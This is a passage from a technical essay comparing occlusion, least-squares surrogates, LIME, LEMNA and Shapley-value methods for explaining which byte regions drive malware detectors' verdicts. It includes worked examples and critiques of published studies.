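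More recent evidence supports the part of this argument about signatures. Yang and colleagues found that ClamAV without the extra patterns had very few decisive positions, with their five methods identifying an average of only 2.3 to 2.7 distinct positions per file. This finding does not show how concentrated the evidence is in a learned model, and the 2018 results have several other possible explanations.

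The experiment counted label changes, so it could miss a large drop in the score that left the label unchanged. Its result is therefore compatible with the few large weights that Sun and colleagues later found in MalConv.

The learned models' scores may also have had more room to fall before the verdict changed. The n-gram model flagged 7.9% of benign files and MalConv 9.3%, whereas AV2 flagged 0.6%. A detector that flags more files tends to keep flagging them after losing some evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because AV1 flagged 5.7% of benign files and still lost more detections than any other product.

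The search used the n-gram model's scores to choose regions, so that model faced the most severe test the search could produce. The antivirus products lost more detections even though the regions were not chosen for them, which strengthens the conclusion that they were more fragile than the n-gram model. The regions were not chosen for MalConv either, so its robustness may partly reflect a poor choice of regions.

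Even for the n-gram model, 0.13% is only a lower bound on the share of files with one decisive region, because the search can miss the most influential region. It follows the half with the larger total effect, which may not contain that region when many regions each contribute a little. Dispersed evidence would therefore make each region less important and the search less reliable. Testing every region in a few hundred of the files would have shown how often the search missed a more influential one.

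Raff and colleagues reported in 2017 that byte n-gram models obtained almost all their information from the PE header, and that 58–61% of the information MalConv used came from there. This is harder to reconcile with evidence spread throughout the file. A 2 KB window can cover most of a small header, so if the n-gram model in the 2018 experiment had the same dependence, overwriting the header should have changed more verdicts, unless the search rarely chose it.

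The header may instead have mainly helped the model to recognise benign files. Removing it from a malicious file would then take away little evidence of malice. Overwriting the first 2 KB of every file, without any search, would distinguish between these two explanations.

Removing one region at a time could give similar results for redundant and dispersed evidence. For example, one detector might add 0.04 to the score for each of twenty suspicious regions, while another gives a high score if any one of three copies of a string is present. Overwriting a single region lowers the first detector's score by 0.04 and leaves the second's unchanged. Both seem robust, even though the second relies on a single string.

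MalConv's design makes some redundancy likely, because if overwriting a region removes a filter's best match, the next-best match elsewhere replaces it. Similarly, if a sequence occurs more than once, an n-gram model that records only whether it occurs will still record it after one copy is overwritten.

Removing several regions together would distinguish the two detectors in the example. The first detector's score would fall by another 0.04 with each suspicious region removed, while the second's would drop only when the last copy was removed.

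## Estimating weights by least squares

Each random mask removes a different combination of several regions. A regression on the detector's outputs then estimates each region's weight, which is how much it contributes to the score. A region can receive a large weight even if removing it alone does not change the score.

### Fitting a linear surrogate

The surrogate is a linear function of the mask,

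g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_d z_d,

where w_0 is a constant and w_i is the weight of region i. The investigator estimates these numbers in four steps:

1. Draw m masks, flipping a coin for each region to decide whether to keep or remove it.
2. Build the file h(z) for each mask z.
3. Submit each file and record the detector's output y.
4. Choose the constant and weights that minimise the sum of (y − g(z))² over all m masks.

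The sum of squares is smallest where its slope with respect to every coefficient is zero. This condition gives d + 1 linear equations, called the normal equations. Let Z be the matrix with one row (1, z_1, …, z_d) for each mask, and let y now stand for the list of outputs. The equations are

ZᵀZ w = Zᵀy.

The least-squares equations require the errors to sum to zero over all masks, and also over the masks that keep any given region. They have a single solution only if the masks separate the regions' effects. This takes at least d + 1 different masks for d regions, and it fails if two regions are always kept or removed together.

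### An example with three regions

Suppose regions A and B hold copies of the same telltale string and region C holds a weak cue. The detector's score is

f = 0.10 + 0.80 max(z_A, z_B) + 0.05 z_C,

so either copy of the string is enough. With only eight masks, an investigator can query them all. The table includes the predictions of the fitted surrogate.

| Regions kept | Score | Surrogate | Score minus surrogate |
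|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B, C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A, C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 1.15 | −0.20 |

The eight scores add up to 5.80. The four scores with A present add up to 3.70, as do the four with B, and the four with C add up to 3.00. The normal equations are therefore

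8w_0 + 4w_A + 4w_B + 4w_C = 5.80
4w_0 + 4w_A + 2w_B + 2w_C = 3.70
4w_0 + 2w_A + 4w_B + 2w_C = 3.70
4w_0 + 2w_A + 2w_B + 4w_C = 3.00.

Subtracting half of the top equation from the one below it leaves 2w_A = 0.80, so w_A = 0.40. Doing the same with the other two equations gives w_B = 0.40 and w_C = 0.05, and the constant is then 0.30.

The occlusion effects of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.05, so the weak cue would look like the only evidence in the file. But the regression gives each copy of the string eight times the weight of the cue.

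The surrogate still approximates the detector poorly. It predicts 1.15 for the whole file, which is higher than any possible score, and it is wrong by 0.20 on every mask. Because it is linear, it has to subtract 0.40 for each missing copy, whereas the real score stays the same when one copy is removed and falls by 0.80 when both are. More queries can't reduce the error, because the fit already uses every mask.

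The weights also don't show that the string is redundant. If the detector needed both copies instead of either one, the weights would still be 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05, and only the constant would change, to −0.10. The occlusion effects do distinguish the two rules and take relatively few queries, so it makes sense to report them alongside the weights.

The regression also works when the detector reports only whether the score reaches 0.5. The investigator can code malicious as 1 and benign as 0 and fit the surrogate to those numbers. A and B each get a weight of 0.50, and C gets 0 because it never changes the label. Removing one region at a time would have produced the same label in every query.

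### A weight as an average effect

When the fit uses all 2^d masks, each region's weight equals the mean score of the masks that keep the region minus the mean score of those that remove it. For region A, this is 0.925 − 0.525 = 0.40.

Every mask without region i has a partner that differs only in keeping i. The difference between the two means is therefore an average over these pairs:

w_i = (1/2^(d−1)) Σ [f(S with i) − f(S)],

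where S runs over all sets of regions that do not include i, and f(S) is the score when the file keeps only the regions in S. This average is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists introduced to measure a player's power in a game. For A, the four differences are 0.80 and 0.80 when B is absent, and 0 and 0 when B is present.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that least squares produces this average. The proof codes a kept region as +1/2 and a removed one as −1/2. Over all masks, the products of two different regions' codes sum to zero, because the regions agree in half of the masks and disagree in the other half. The normal equations then separate into one equation per region, and the solution to each is that region's Banzhaf value.

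The connection predates this proof, and Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit it to Hammer and Holzman. They also extend it to masks that keep each region with a probability p other than one half. The weight is still an average of the same differences, but more likely sets count for more.

In the example, the weight of A becomes 0.80(1 − p), because A matters only when B is missing. It is 0.72 for p = 0.1, 0.40 for p = 0.5 and 0.08 for p = 0.9. The weights approach the occlusion effects as p approaches 1, and the effects of adding single regions to a blank file as p approaches 0. The two procedures from the previous section are therefore limiting cases of this regression.

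The choice of p matters most when a file holds many copies of the same evidence. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied a detector that responds only if a whole shape is visible. If the shape spans q regions, each receives a weight of 1/2^(q−1). The same factor applies when any one of q copies is enough to trigger the detector. With ten copies of a string worth 0.80, each region holding a copy receives a weight of less than 0.002, because masks that keep each region with probability 0.5 almost always leave at least one copy in place. Keeping each region with probability 0.1 would raise the weight to about 0.31. However, most of each file would then be fill, increasing the concern about missingness bias, and a feature-based model would usually lose the headers.

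A sample of masks doesn't balance the regions perfectly. If the masks that keep A happen to keep C more often than the others do, the difference in means attributes some of C's effect to A. Regression corrects for this by estimating all the weights together. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight datasets, using 20 queries per feature. On a dataset with 241 features of Android apps, the median squared error, relative to the size of the true values, was 0.0012 for regression and 0.0553 for differences in means based on the same kind of sample. They also query each mask together with its opposite, so that every region is present in exactly half of the files. The remaining error depends on the number of queries.

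### What LIME adds

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which adds two terms to the least-squares problem. It minimises

Σ π(z) (y − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where π(z) is larger for masks closer to the original file and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates.

The proximity weight is meant to keep the explanation local. A detector may behave very differently on a file that is mostly fill, and a linear function is more likely to match the detector over a small range. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered file and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight declines with distance.

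The complexity penalty limits the number of nonzero weights, because an explanation with hundreds of them is hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K. They choose the K regions with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so sets many weights to exactly zero. They then refit the weights of those K regions by ordinary least squares.

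Both additions can hide redundant evidence. With K = 1, the example's surrogate would include A or B but not both. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, show that the Banzhaf interpretation still holds when the fit uses only selected variables, so the chosen region would keep its weight of 0.40. An analyst who saw only that region would reasonably expect the score to fall when it is removed, but the score does not fall.

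The effect of the proximity weight is easiest to see through a result from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*. If D² is the number of removed regions, weighting coin-flip masks by π(z) has the same effect as drawing masks that keep each region with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

With σ = 1, p is 0.73 and the weight of A falls from 0.40 to 0.22. With σ = 0.25, p is about 0.9999999 and the weights of A and B are nearly zero. A very local surrogate therefore misses redundant evidence, just as removing one region at a time does.

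Tan and colleagues also blame small values of σ for LIME's instability. With 20 regions and σ = 0.25, a mask that removes one region has a proximity weight of about 10^(−7), and a mask that removes ten has a proximity weight of about 10^(−70), so the queries have almost no influence on the fit. The version they analyse also has a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared region weights to the quantity being minimised and so pushes every region weight towards zero. On one image, two runs with 16,384 masks each produced explanations whose similarity was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose drawing masks close to the original and dropping the proximity weights, which gives the same answer in the limit but needs far fewer samples.

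This criticism depends on how the software measures distance. Garreau and Mardaoui say that LIME uses cosine distance by default for images, also with a width of 0.25. By their formula, a mask that removes half of the regions keeps a weight of about 0.50. Two investigators could therefore both report a width of 0.25 but fit very different surrogates. Garreau and Mardaoui also consider the default ridge penalty negligible with 1,000 masks and about 100 regions.

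Methods also differ in how they draw masks. The 2016 paper draws the number of regions to keep, then chooses which ones, so nearly full and nearly empty masks are more common than with coin flips. With this sampling, the Banzhaf interpretation no longer holds exactly.

Researchers have since modified every step of LIME. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort the problems that these variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They warn that the problems are linked, and that making an explanation more local can make it slower to compute. No variant removes the limit shown in the example, where even the best linear surrogate is wrong by 0.20 on every mask.

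### Regression on executable files

Sun and colleagues applied LIME's approach to Windows malware in a 2022 preprint, which PeerJ Computer Science published in revised form in 2023. They trained two raw-byte models, MalConv and one they call AvastNet, which has four convolutional layers followed by four fully connected layers and reads at most 512 KB. The journal version added the gradient-boosted model released with EMBER.

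The training collection combined 10,868 malicious files from a Microsoft competition and 9,814 benign files from a new Windows 7 machine with 180 software packages installed. MalConv reached 96.1% accuracy and AvastNet 97.5% on the roughly one-tenth of each class held out for testing.

Both networks may have learned from this collection to treat a PE header as a sign of a benign file. The competition's malicious files lack headers, and Sun and colleagues do not mention removing headers from the benign files. To have complete programs to analyse, Sun and colleagues downloaded 88 more malicious files from the same nine malware families. MalConv detected only 68 of these (77%) and AvastNet 72. The gradient-boosted model, which its developers had trained on a different collection, detected 77 files.

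Other differences between the two sets of malware could also explain the lower detection rates. But if the networks did learn this shortcut, header regions would tend to receive negative weights because of how the researchers assembled the training data, and the result would not apply to MalConv in general.

Leaving out the constant, as Sun and colleagues did, also distorts the weights. In the three-region example, the weights rise from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05 to 0.55, 0.55 and 0.20, which makes the weak cue appear four times as important. With coin-flip masks and d regions, each weight shifts by 2/(d + 1) times the missing constant, so the distortion is large for a file cut into ten regions but small for one cut into several hundred. It is easy to avoid because including the constant adds only one unknown to the fit.

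The study's printed formula sets the proximity weight equal to the distance from the original file, so the original would get zero weight and the most heavily altered copies would get the most. LIME is meant to do the opposite. Sun and colleagues also call the problem ordinary least squares, which weights every mask equally, so their code may not have used the printed formula. They do not report how many masks they used for each fit.

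### The "fast least square method"

To reduce the work, Sun and colleagues combined regression with the halving search from 2018. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the file into n sections and estimate their weights by least squares.
2. Select the section with the largest weight and divide it into n pieces.
3. Overwrite each piece in turn with zeros, leaving the rest of the file intact, and query the detector.
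4. Select the piece whose removal gives the lowest score.
5. Divide that piece and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the selected piece is no longer than a chosen size.

The printed pseudocode and the preprint's text together describe this procedure, although the pseudocode contains slips, including a loop that never tests the last piece.

Regression affects only the choice of the first section. Suppose the first division of the example's file puts A and B in different sections. The regression gives both sections a weight of 0.40, and the search continues in the one containing A. The copy in B is then always present, so every comparison ties, as in the halving search. Like that search, the method can also choose the section with the largest total weight and miss the most influential region.

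Using regression in every round, and keeping the other sections among the regions, would solve the problem with A and B. Each round would have n pieces, n − 1 other sections and a constant to estimate, so it would need at least 2n queries instead of n. The extra queries are worthwhile because the search could then find a duplicated string, although it could still follow the wrong section at the start.

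Sun and colleagues say their method reduces the computational complexity of finding the most influential region from the cube of the file's length to its logarithm. The number of rounds does grow logarithmically. Narrowing a 2 MiB file to a 4,096-byte region, with eight sections per round, takes three rounds. The first needs at least nine queries to fit eight weights and a constant, and the other two take eight each, for a total of 25, compared with 513 for removing every 4,096-byte region separately.

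The cube describes the arithmetic needed to solve the normal equations with a separate unknown for every position in the file, whereas the logarithm describes the number of queries. Dividing the file into regions removes most of the arithmetic. According to Liu and colleagues, the fit takes a number of operations proportional to md², where m is the number of masks and d the number of regions. For 512 regions and 10,240 masks, that is about 2.7 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. The 10,240 queries would take about an hour at the average pace of Sun and colleagues' MalConv runs, roughly 0.35 seconds per query including the time to alter the file.

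The fast method also produces less information than a full regression. It returns one region and the weights for the n large sections of the first round. A full regression estimates a weight for every region, and Sun and colleagues needed those weights for their statistics on how weights vary within files.

Their whole procedure needed many more queries than one logarithmic search. It alternated between searching and changing the file for up to 200 rounds, and used an average of 1,805 queries for MalConv, 1,921 for AvastNet and 6,210 for the gradient-boosted model. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2023), one reviewer called the reliance on many queries a critical limitation. Sun and colleagues responded in the published article that malware detectors do not usually limit queries, since scanning one computer can require millions of them. This is fair for a detector installed on the investigator's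 own machine, but an online service can restrict how many files each user submits.

### Replacing the line with a mixture

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) tried to correct two faults of linear surrogates in security applications. A single line fits badly where the detector's output bends sharply, and ordinary regression treats neighbouring inputs as unrelated, although a sequence of instructions may matter only as a whole.

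To address the first fault, LEMNA uses a mixture of K linear regressions, each with its own coefficients and share of the data. It fits them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning each altered input to one regression and refitting each regression to its assigned inputs, until the regressions barely change. The explanation consists of the coefficients of the regression that best matches the detector near the original input.

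LEMNA addresses the second fault with a constraint called the fused lasso. Within each line, the absolute differences between neighbouring coefficients must sum to at most S. A small S forces neighbours to have similar weights, so they tend to enter the explanation as a group. This could help when a region boundary splits a piece of code, but it would wrongly spread a header's large weight over neighbouring regions that should have almost none.

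Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a PDF malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. Neither model labels executable files as malicious or benign. Using 500 altered copies per explanation, the researchers compared each model's output for the original input with the surrogate's prediction. For PDF malware, the root mean square error was 0.118 with LIME and 0.026 with LEMNA. For function starts, it was 0.15 to 0.18 with LIME and at most 0.02 with LEMNA. Removing the five inputs that LEMNA ranked highest changed at least 75% of the function-start verdicts.

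A lower error at the original input does not guarantee better weights. In the three-region example, a mixture of two lines with constant terms can reproduce all eight scores exactly. One line covers the six masks with at least one copy of the string, and the other covers the two masks with neither. The original file falls under the first line, which gives A, B and C weights of 0, 0 and 0.05. These weights give the same misleading explanation as the occlusion effects. The single line still identifies A and B, although it has some error on every mask.

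For function-start detection, Guo and colleagues set the fused lasso bound S to 0.0001, so no two coefficients in the same linear component can differ by more than that amount. The ranking of inputs then depends on tiny differences. For the PDF classifier, whose features are mostly unrelated, they set S to 10,000, which in effect switches the constraint off, so LEMNA's advantage there must come mainly from the mixture.

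An independent comparison soon gave less favourable results for LEMNA. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested six methods on two detectors of Android malware, one of PDF malware and one of vulnerabilities in source code. They removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured how much of the original score remained on average, so lower values are better. LIME did better than LEMNA on all four systems. On PDF malware, the values were 0.257 for LIME and 0.405 for LEMNA. LEMNA also took about three minutes per input on average, compared with 0.2 seconds for LIME.

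Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three lines instead of six, which may account for part of the difference. They still recommend LIME over LEMNA for anyone who has only black-box access. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in security, notes that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP. In Warnecke and colleagues' accuracy test, however, SHAP did worse than LEMNA on three of the four systems. The published evidence was therefore mixed at best when Sun and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a nonlinear surrogate like LEMNA would improve their method.

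Neither LIME nor LEMNA was stable in the 2019 tests. When Warnecke and colleagues repeated an explanation, on average fewer than half of the top-ranked inputs stayed the same. On an Android detector that reads sequences of instructions, the overlap was only 4% for LIME and 1.6% for LEMNA. Some of these apps contained more than 500,000 instructions, and each explanation used 500 altered copies, so there were far too few equations to determine the weights. Dividing an executable into 50 regions avoids this problem, because 500 queries then give ten equations per weight.

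The same tests exposed a problem that using regions does not solve. If nearly all the altered copies receive the same label, the regression has almost nothing to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that a usable explanation could require as few as 5% of the copies to change class, but only 31% of the benign apps in one Android dataset reached that level. Removing content often makes malware look benign but rarely makes a benign program look malicious. Label-only regression is therefore better suited to explaining why a detector flagged a file than why it passed one.

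## Shapley values and regions that depend on one another

Least squares on coin-flip masks gives very little weight to evidence that occurs many times in a file, and its weights need not add up to the change in score they are meant to explain. The Shapley value averages the same differences in another way, so that its weights always add up to that change and shrink more slowly as the number of copies grows. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together.

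### An average over orders

Suppose an investigator starts with a file made entirely of fill and restores its regions one at a time, in random order. The change in the score on restoring region i depends on which regions are already in place. The Shapley value φ_i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Many orders put the same set of regions before i, so the average can run over sets instead:

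φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of regions that do not include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

In the three-region example from the previous section, A and B hold copies of a string that adds 0.80 to the score, and C holds a cue that adds 0.05. Restoring A raises the score by 0.80 if B has not yet been restored, and otherwise has no effect. A comes before B in half of the possible orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.40. B also gets 0.40, and C gets 0.05.

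Within any one order, the changes add up to the score of the whole file minus the score of the blank file, because each change starts where the last one ended. The averages therefore have the same total:

φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(original file) − f(blank file).

Here the total is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The same formula works with labels coded as 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If the detector labels the original file malicious and the blank one benign, the Shapley values add up to 1, and A and B get 0.50 each. If it labels both files malicious, the values add up to 0, so they can't all be positive.

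Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this additivity property local accuracy. Their paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and shows that Shapley values are the only additive weights that satisfy local accuracy and two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, the feature's weight does not fall. The weights are unique only once the investigator has chosen the regions and the fill.

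### Shapley values from a regression

Shapley values also solve a least-squares problem. It uses the same linear surrogate as before but gives each mask the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where s is the number of regions that the mask keeps and C(d, s) is the number of masks that keep s regions. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the detector exactly on the blank file and on the original. The constant then has to equal the blank file's score, and the region weights have to add up to the difference between the two scores. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. They point out that LIME's proximity weights, which its designers chose by judgement, do not produce Shapley values.

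With three regions, the remaining six masks all have a weight of 1/3. A and B are interchangeable, so both get some weight a, and C must get 0.85 − 2a. The squared errors then add up to a multiple of

(0.80 − 2a)² + (0.80 − a)² + a²,

which is smallest at a = 0.40. This gives the same weights as averaging over orders.

These weights are also the ordinary least-squares weights, but the constant has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10. The surrogate now correctly predicts 0.95 for the original file, where the earlier one predicted 1.15, but it is wrong by 0.40 on the four masks that keep exactly one copy of the string. The earlier surrogate was wrong by 0.20 on all eight masks, so forcing an exact match at the two extremes has doubled the total squared error.

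### Which masks to sample

An exact fit for d regions requires all 2^d masks, so Kernel SHAP queries the detector with only a sample of them. It favours masks that keep very few or nearly all of the regions. With 50 regions, it draws masks that keep one region about 13 times as often as masks that keep 25.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace this rule, which they consider heuristic, with one from the theory of regression. The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much that row can influence the fit. Computing these scores normally requires listing every row, which is impossible with 2^d masks. Musco and Witter prove that in this problem a mask's leverage score is simply 1/C(d, s). All masks of the same size therefore have the same score, and the scores for each size add up to 1. Sampling in proportion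 to leverage takes two steps:

1. Choose a size s from 1 to d − 1, with every size equally likely.
2. Choose s regions at random to keep.

The regression then adjusts each mask's weight for how often the procedure draws it. The full method, Leverage SHAP, also queries the opposite of each mask and avoids repeating masks.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries grows in proportion to d log d. With high probability, the surrogate's squared error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The squared error of the weights is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ measures how badly even the best surrogate fits. γ is 0 if every region contributes separately, and about 3.9 in the example with two copies of a string. The guarantee is therefore weaker for files with redundant evidence, and the error grew with γ in the paper's experiments.

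Musco and Witter tested the method on eight tabular datasets, using small XGBoost models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. Its error averaged about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP software. With ten queries per feature, it reduced mean squared error by between 29% (on a health survey) and 92% (on California housing data), except on one tiny dataset where both methods were essentially exact. Querying masks in opposite pairs helped more, reducing the error by a factor of about four or more. The standard software already does this, but someone who writes their own regression for byte regions could easily leave it out.

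Later work has adopted the sampling rule. *PolySHAP* (2026) combines it with a surrogate that has extra terms for groups of features, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that such a regression, solved exactly, still returns the Shapley values. In the three-region example, one extra term for A and B together makes the surrogate exact:

g(z) = 0.10 + 0.80 z_A + 0.80 z_B − 0.80 z_A z_B + 0.05 z_C.

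Splitting the −0.80 equally between A and B brings each back to 0.40. The negative sign also shows that the copies are redundant, which you cannot tell from the region weights alone. If the detector needed both copies, the only term involving A and B would be +0.80 z_A z_B. Estimating such terms requires many more queries, since 50 regions have 1,225 pairs.

### Several copies of one string

The definitions give different values when there are more than two copies. Suppose k regions each hold a copy of a string, the score rises by 0.80 if at least one copy is present, and nothing else in the file affects it. A copy then changes the score only when every other copy is missing. Each definition multiplies 0.80 by the probability that the others are all missing, but each calculates that probability under a different assumption about the other regions.

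The occlusion effect is measured with all the other copies present, so the chance that they are absent is zero when there are two or more copies. Coin-flip masks remove all k − 1 other copies with probability 1/2^(k−1). For the Shapley value, the others are absent only if the copy comes first among the k copies in a random order, which has probability 1/k.

| Copies | Occlusion effect | Weight from coin-flip masks | Shapley value |
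|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.08 |

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. With four copies, the occlusion effect is zero because overwriting one copy changes nothing. The 0.10 is the average effect of a copy when a coin flip decides whether each other region stays. The 0.20 is the Shapley value, an equal share of the 0.80 that the copies contribute together. An analyst needs the occlusion effect to tell whether a single edit would change the verdict, but the Shapley value is better for finding the string. With ten copies, an estimation error of 0.01 would hide the coin-flip weight but not the Shapley value.

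This advantage depends on files that are mostly fill, so missingness bias is again a concern. If masks keep each region with probability p, the weight of one of k copies is 0.80(1 − p)^(k−1). Averaging this over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.80/k. With ten copies, 89% of this value comes from p below 0.2, where masks replace more than 80% of regions on average.

Copying also affects how much credit other evidence gets. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study games in which each new player adds less as the group grows. They prove that when a player splits into two identical copies, the copies' combined Shapley value is at least the original player's, while their combined Banzhaf value, the quantity estimated with coin-flip masks, stays the same. The Banzhaf total falls with further copies.

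For example, suppose a detector adds 0.80 to a file's score if it finds either of two strings, each in its own region. Both regions have a Shapley value of 0.40. If a third region contains another copy of the first string, each region's value becomes 0.27. The first string's total rises to 0.53 and the other string's falls to 0.27, although the detector still treats the two strings the same way. The Banzhaf totals would be 0.40 and 0.20. An investigator can cause the same shift without changing the file by splitting a region that contains two copies of a string into two regions with one copy each.

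For the same reason, adding up the Shapley values of small regions does not give the value of the region they form together. With four copies of the string, the values of two copies add up to 0.40. If the investigator merges those two copies into one region, only three regions contain the string, and the merged region gets 0.27. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) calculated SHAP values for the individual bytes of programs, including the WannaCry worm, and added up the values of neighbouring bytes that pushed in the same direction. The calculation started after the network's embedding layer, so it required access to the model.

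### The argument against SHAP for malware

In September 2026, Mohseni and colleagues argued that SHAP is not a reliable explanation of malware on its own. They do not dispute the arithmetic. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The analyst's choices of features, fill and background data define a game, and SHAP values describe only that game.
2. The parts of an executable depend on one another. Packing, for instance, changes a file's byte counts, entropy and strings together.
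3. If the analyst fills in missing features independently of those that remain, the detector has to score combinations unlike those in real files.
4. If the analyst instead fills them in to match the remaining features, SHAP credits features that the detector never uses.
5. Neither kind of SHAP value is therefore guaranteed to describe malicious behaviour.

The third and fourth steps refer to different value functions, which are rules for scoring a set S of known features. The interventional version averages f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from background files regardless of x_S. The conditional version averages f(X) only over files whose features in S match x_S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

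The paper's first lemma supports the third step. If groups of features are statistically dependent, then combining some groups from one file with the rest from another produces feature vectors whose distribution differs from that of real files. The proof is short because the two distributions are the same exactly when the groups are independent. But the lemma doesn't establish Mohseni and colleagues' stronger claim that no real executable would have such combinations, since the mixtures can have a different distribution and still be largely plausible files. It also doesn't show how far the detector's scores on the mixtures distort the attribution.

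The second lemma is the dilution result. Suppose m features each reveal the same underlying fact about a file, such as which packer produced it, and the detector uses only the first of them. The conditional SHAP value of every feature is then

(f(x) − average score) / m.

We can prove this by adding the features in a random order. Before any feature is known, the expected score is the average over all files. Whichever feature comes first reveals the fact and so determines the detector's output. The expected score jumps from the average to f(x), and the later features add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each receives 1/m of the jump. If the file scores 0.80 above average and there are four such features, each gets 0.20, including the three that the detector ignores.

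These are the same numbers as for four copies of a string, but the cause is different. In the string example, the detector could use any of the four copies. Here it uses only one feature, and the others get credit because they predict that feature well in the data.

The third lemma extends this to features that are only correlated. If a detector's score g(B) depends on feature B alone, the conditional value of another feature R is

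½ (average of g(B) over files with the same R − average of g(B) over all files).

According to the fourth lemma, the sign of this expression can change with the data. Suppose a detector gives high-entropy files a score of 0.9 and all others 0.1, and half of all files have high entropy, so the average score is 0.5. If 80% of the files with a feature the detector doesn't use have high entropy, their average score is 0.74 and the feature gets a value of 0.12. In another collection where the proportion is 20%, the same feature gets a value of −0.12 with the same detector.

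### What the experiments measured

Mohseni and colleagues trained detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost, two libraries for gradient-boosted trees, on three collections of features from Windows programs: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. All six detectors were accurate, with AUCs from 0.953 to 0.996.

On EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, byte entropy and strings were correlated, as the second step of the argument requires. For EMBER-2024, the researchers used a different measure, which is positive when two groups of features give more information about the verdict together than separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among header fields, imports, digital signatures and the tables that locate parts of the file. This is weaker support for the first lemma, because two independent features can also be informative only in combination. For example, if a verdict depends on whether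 two coin flips match, knowing one flip doesn't help predict the verdict.

The dilution test used only EMBER-2018. The researchers added an exact copy of each of 20 features and measured how much attribution the originals lost. With LightGBM, the originals' total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% that the lemma predicts for one copy. The detector's accuracy did not change.

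Other results fit the lemma less well. It predicts that the original feature's loss of attribution keeps growing as copies are added, reaching 90% with nine copies. With up to 100 copies per group, LightGBM's loss instead levelled off at 40–50%, with a mean of 44.6%. XGBoost was much less stable, with a mean loss of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, and some originals gained attribution.

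Mohseni and colleagues explain that LightGBM rarely splits on the additional copies and that XGBoost chooses erratically between identical ones. That explanation makes it doubtful that the experiment tested the lemma. A detector trained before the copies existed could not split on them, so the researchers must have retrained it with the copies included, although the paper describes the detectors as held fixed. The retrained detector would use some of the copies, so giving them credit would be correct. A learner that chose between two identical features at random would also move about half of the credit to the copy.

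Conditional SHAP values would credit every copy, whether or not the detector split on it. The levelling off therefore suggests that the software computed something else, possibly using TreeSHAP, the usual fast algorithm for tree models. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that TreeSHAP's common "path-dependent" version estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional game, even with unlimited data. This version can also rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function, which might account for some of XGBoost's instability.

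The experiment shows that an analyst can't judge a signal's importance from one feature when the table contains similar features. But it is much weaker evidence for the 1/m formula than the match between 0.495 and 0.50 suggests.

### What carries over to byte regions

All these experiments use tables of features, but someone with black-box access overwrites bytes. Sarpong and Commey classify a fixed fill as a third value function, the single-reference value. This is the interventional value function with one background input instead of many.

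The second, third and fourth lemmas depend on inferring missing features from the ones that remain, so they do not apply when the investigator overwrites regions with a fixed fill. If a detector never reads a region, overwriting that region leaves every score unchanged, whatever else the mask removes. All the differences in the Shapley formula are then zero, and so is the region's value, regardless of correlations in the data. A region's weight can still change sign if the fill changes, but not if only the collection of files changes.

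Dilution can still occur among regions that the detector uses, as with the copies of a string. Unread regions are also rarer than one might expect. For example, EMBER features include counts of every byte in the file, so overwriting any region with different content changes at least one input to a model trained on them.

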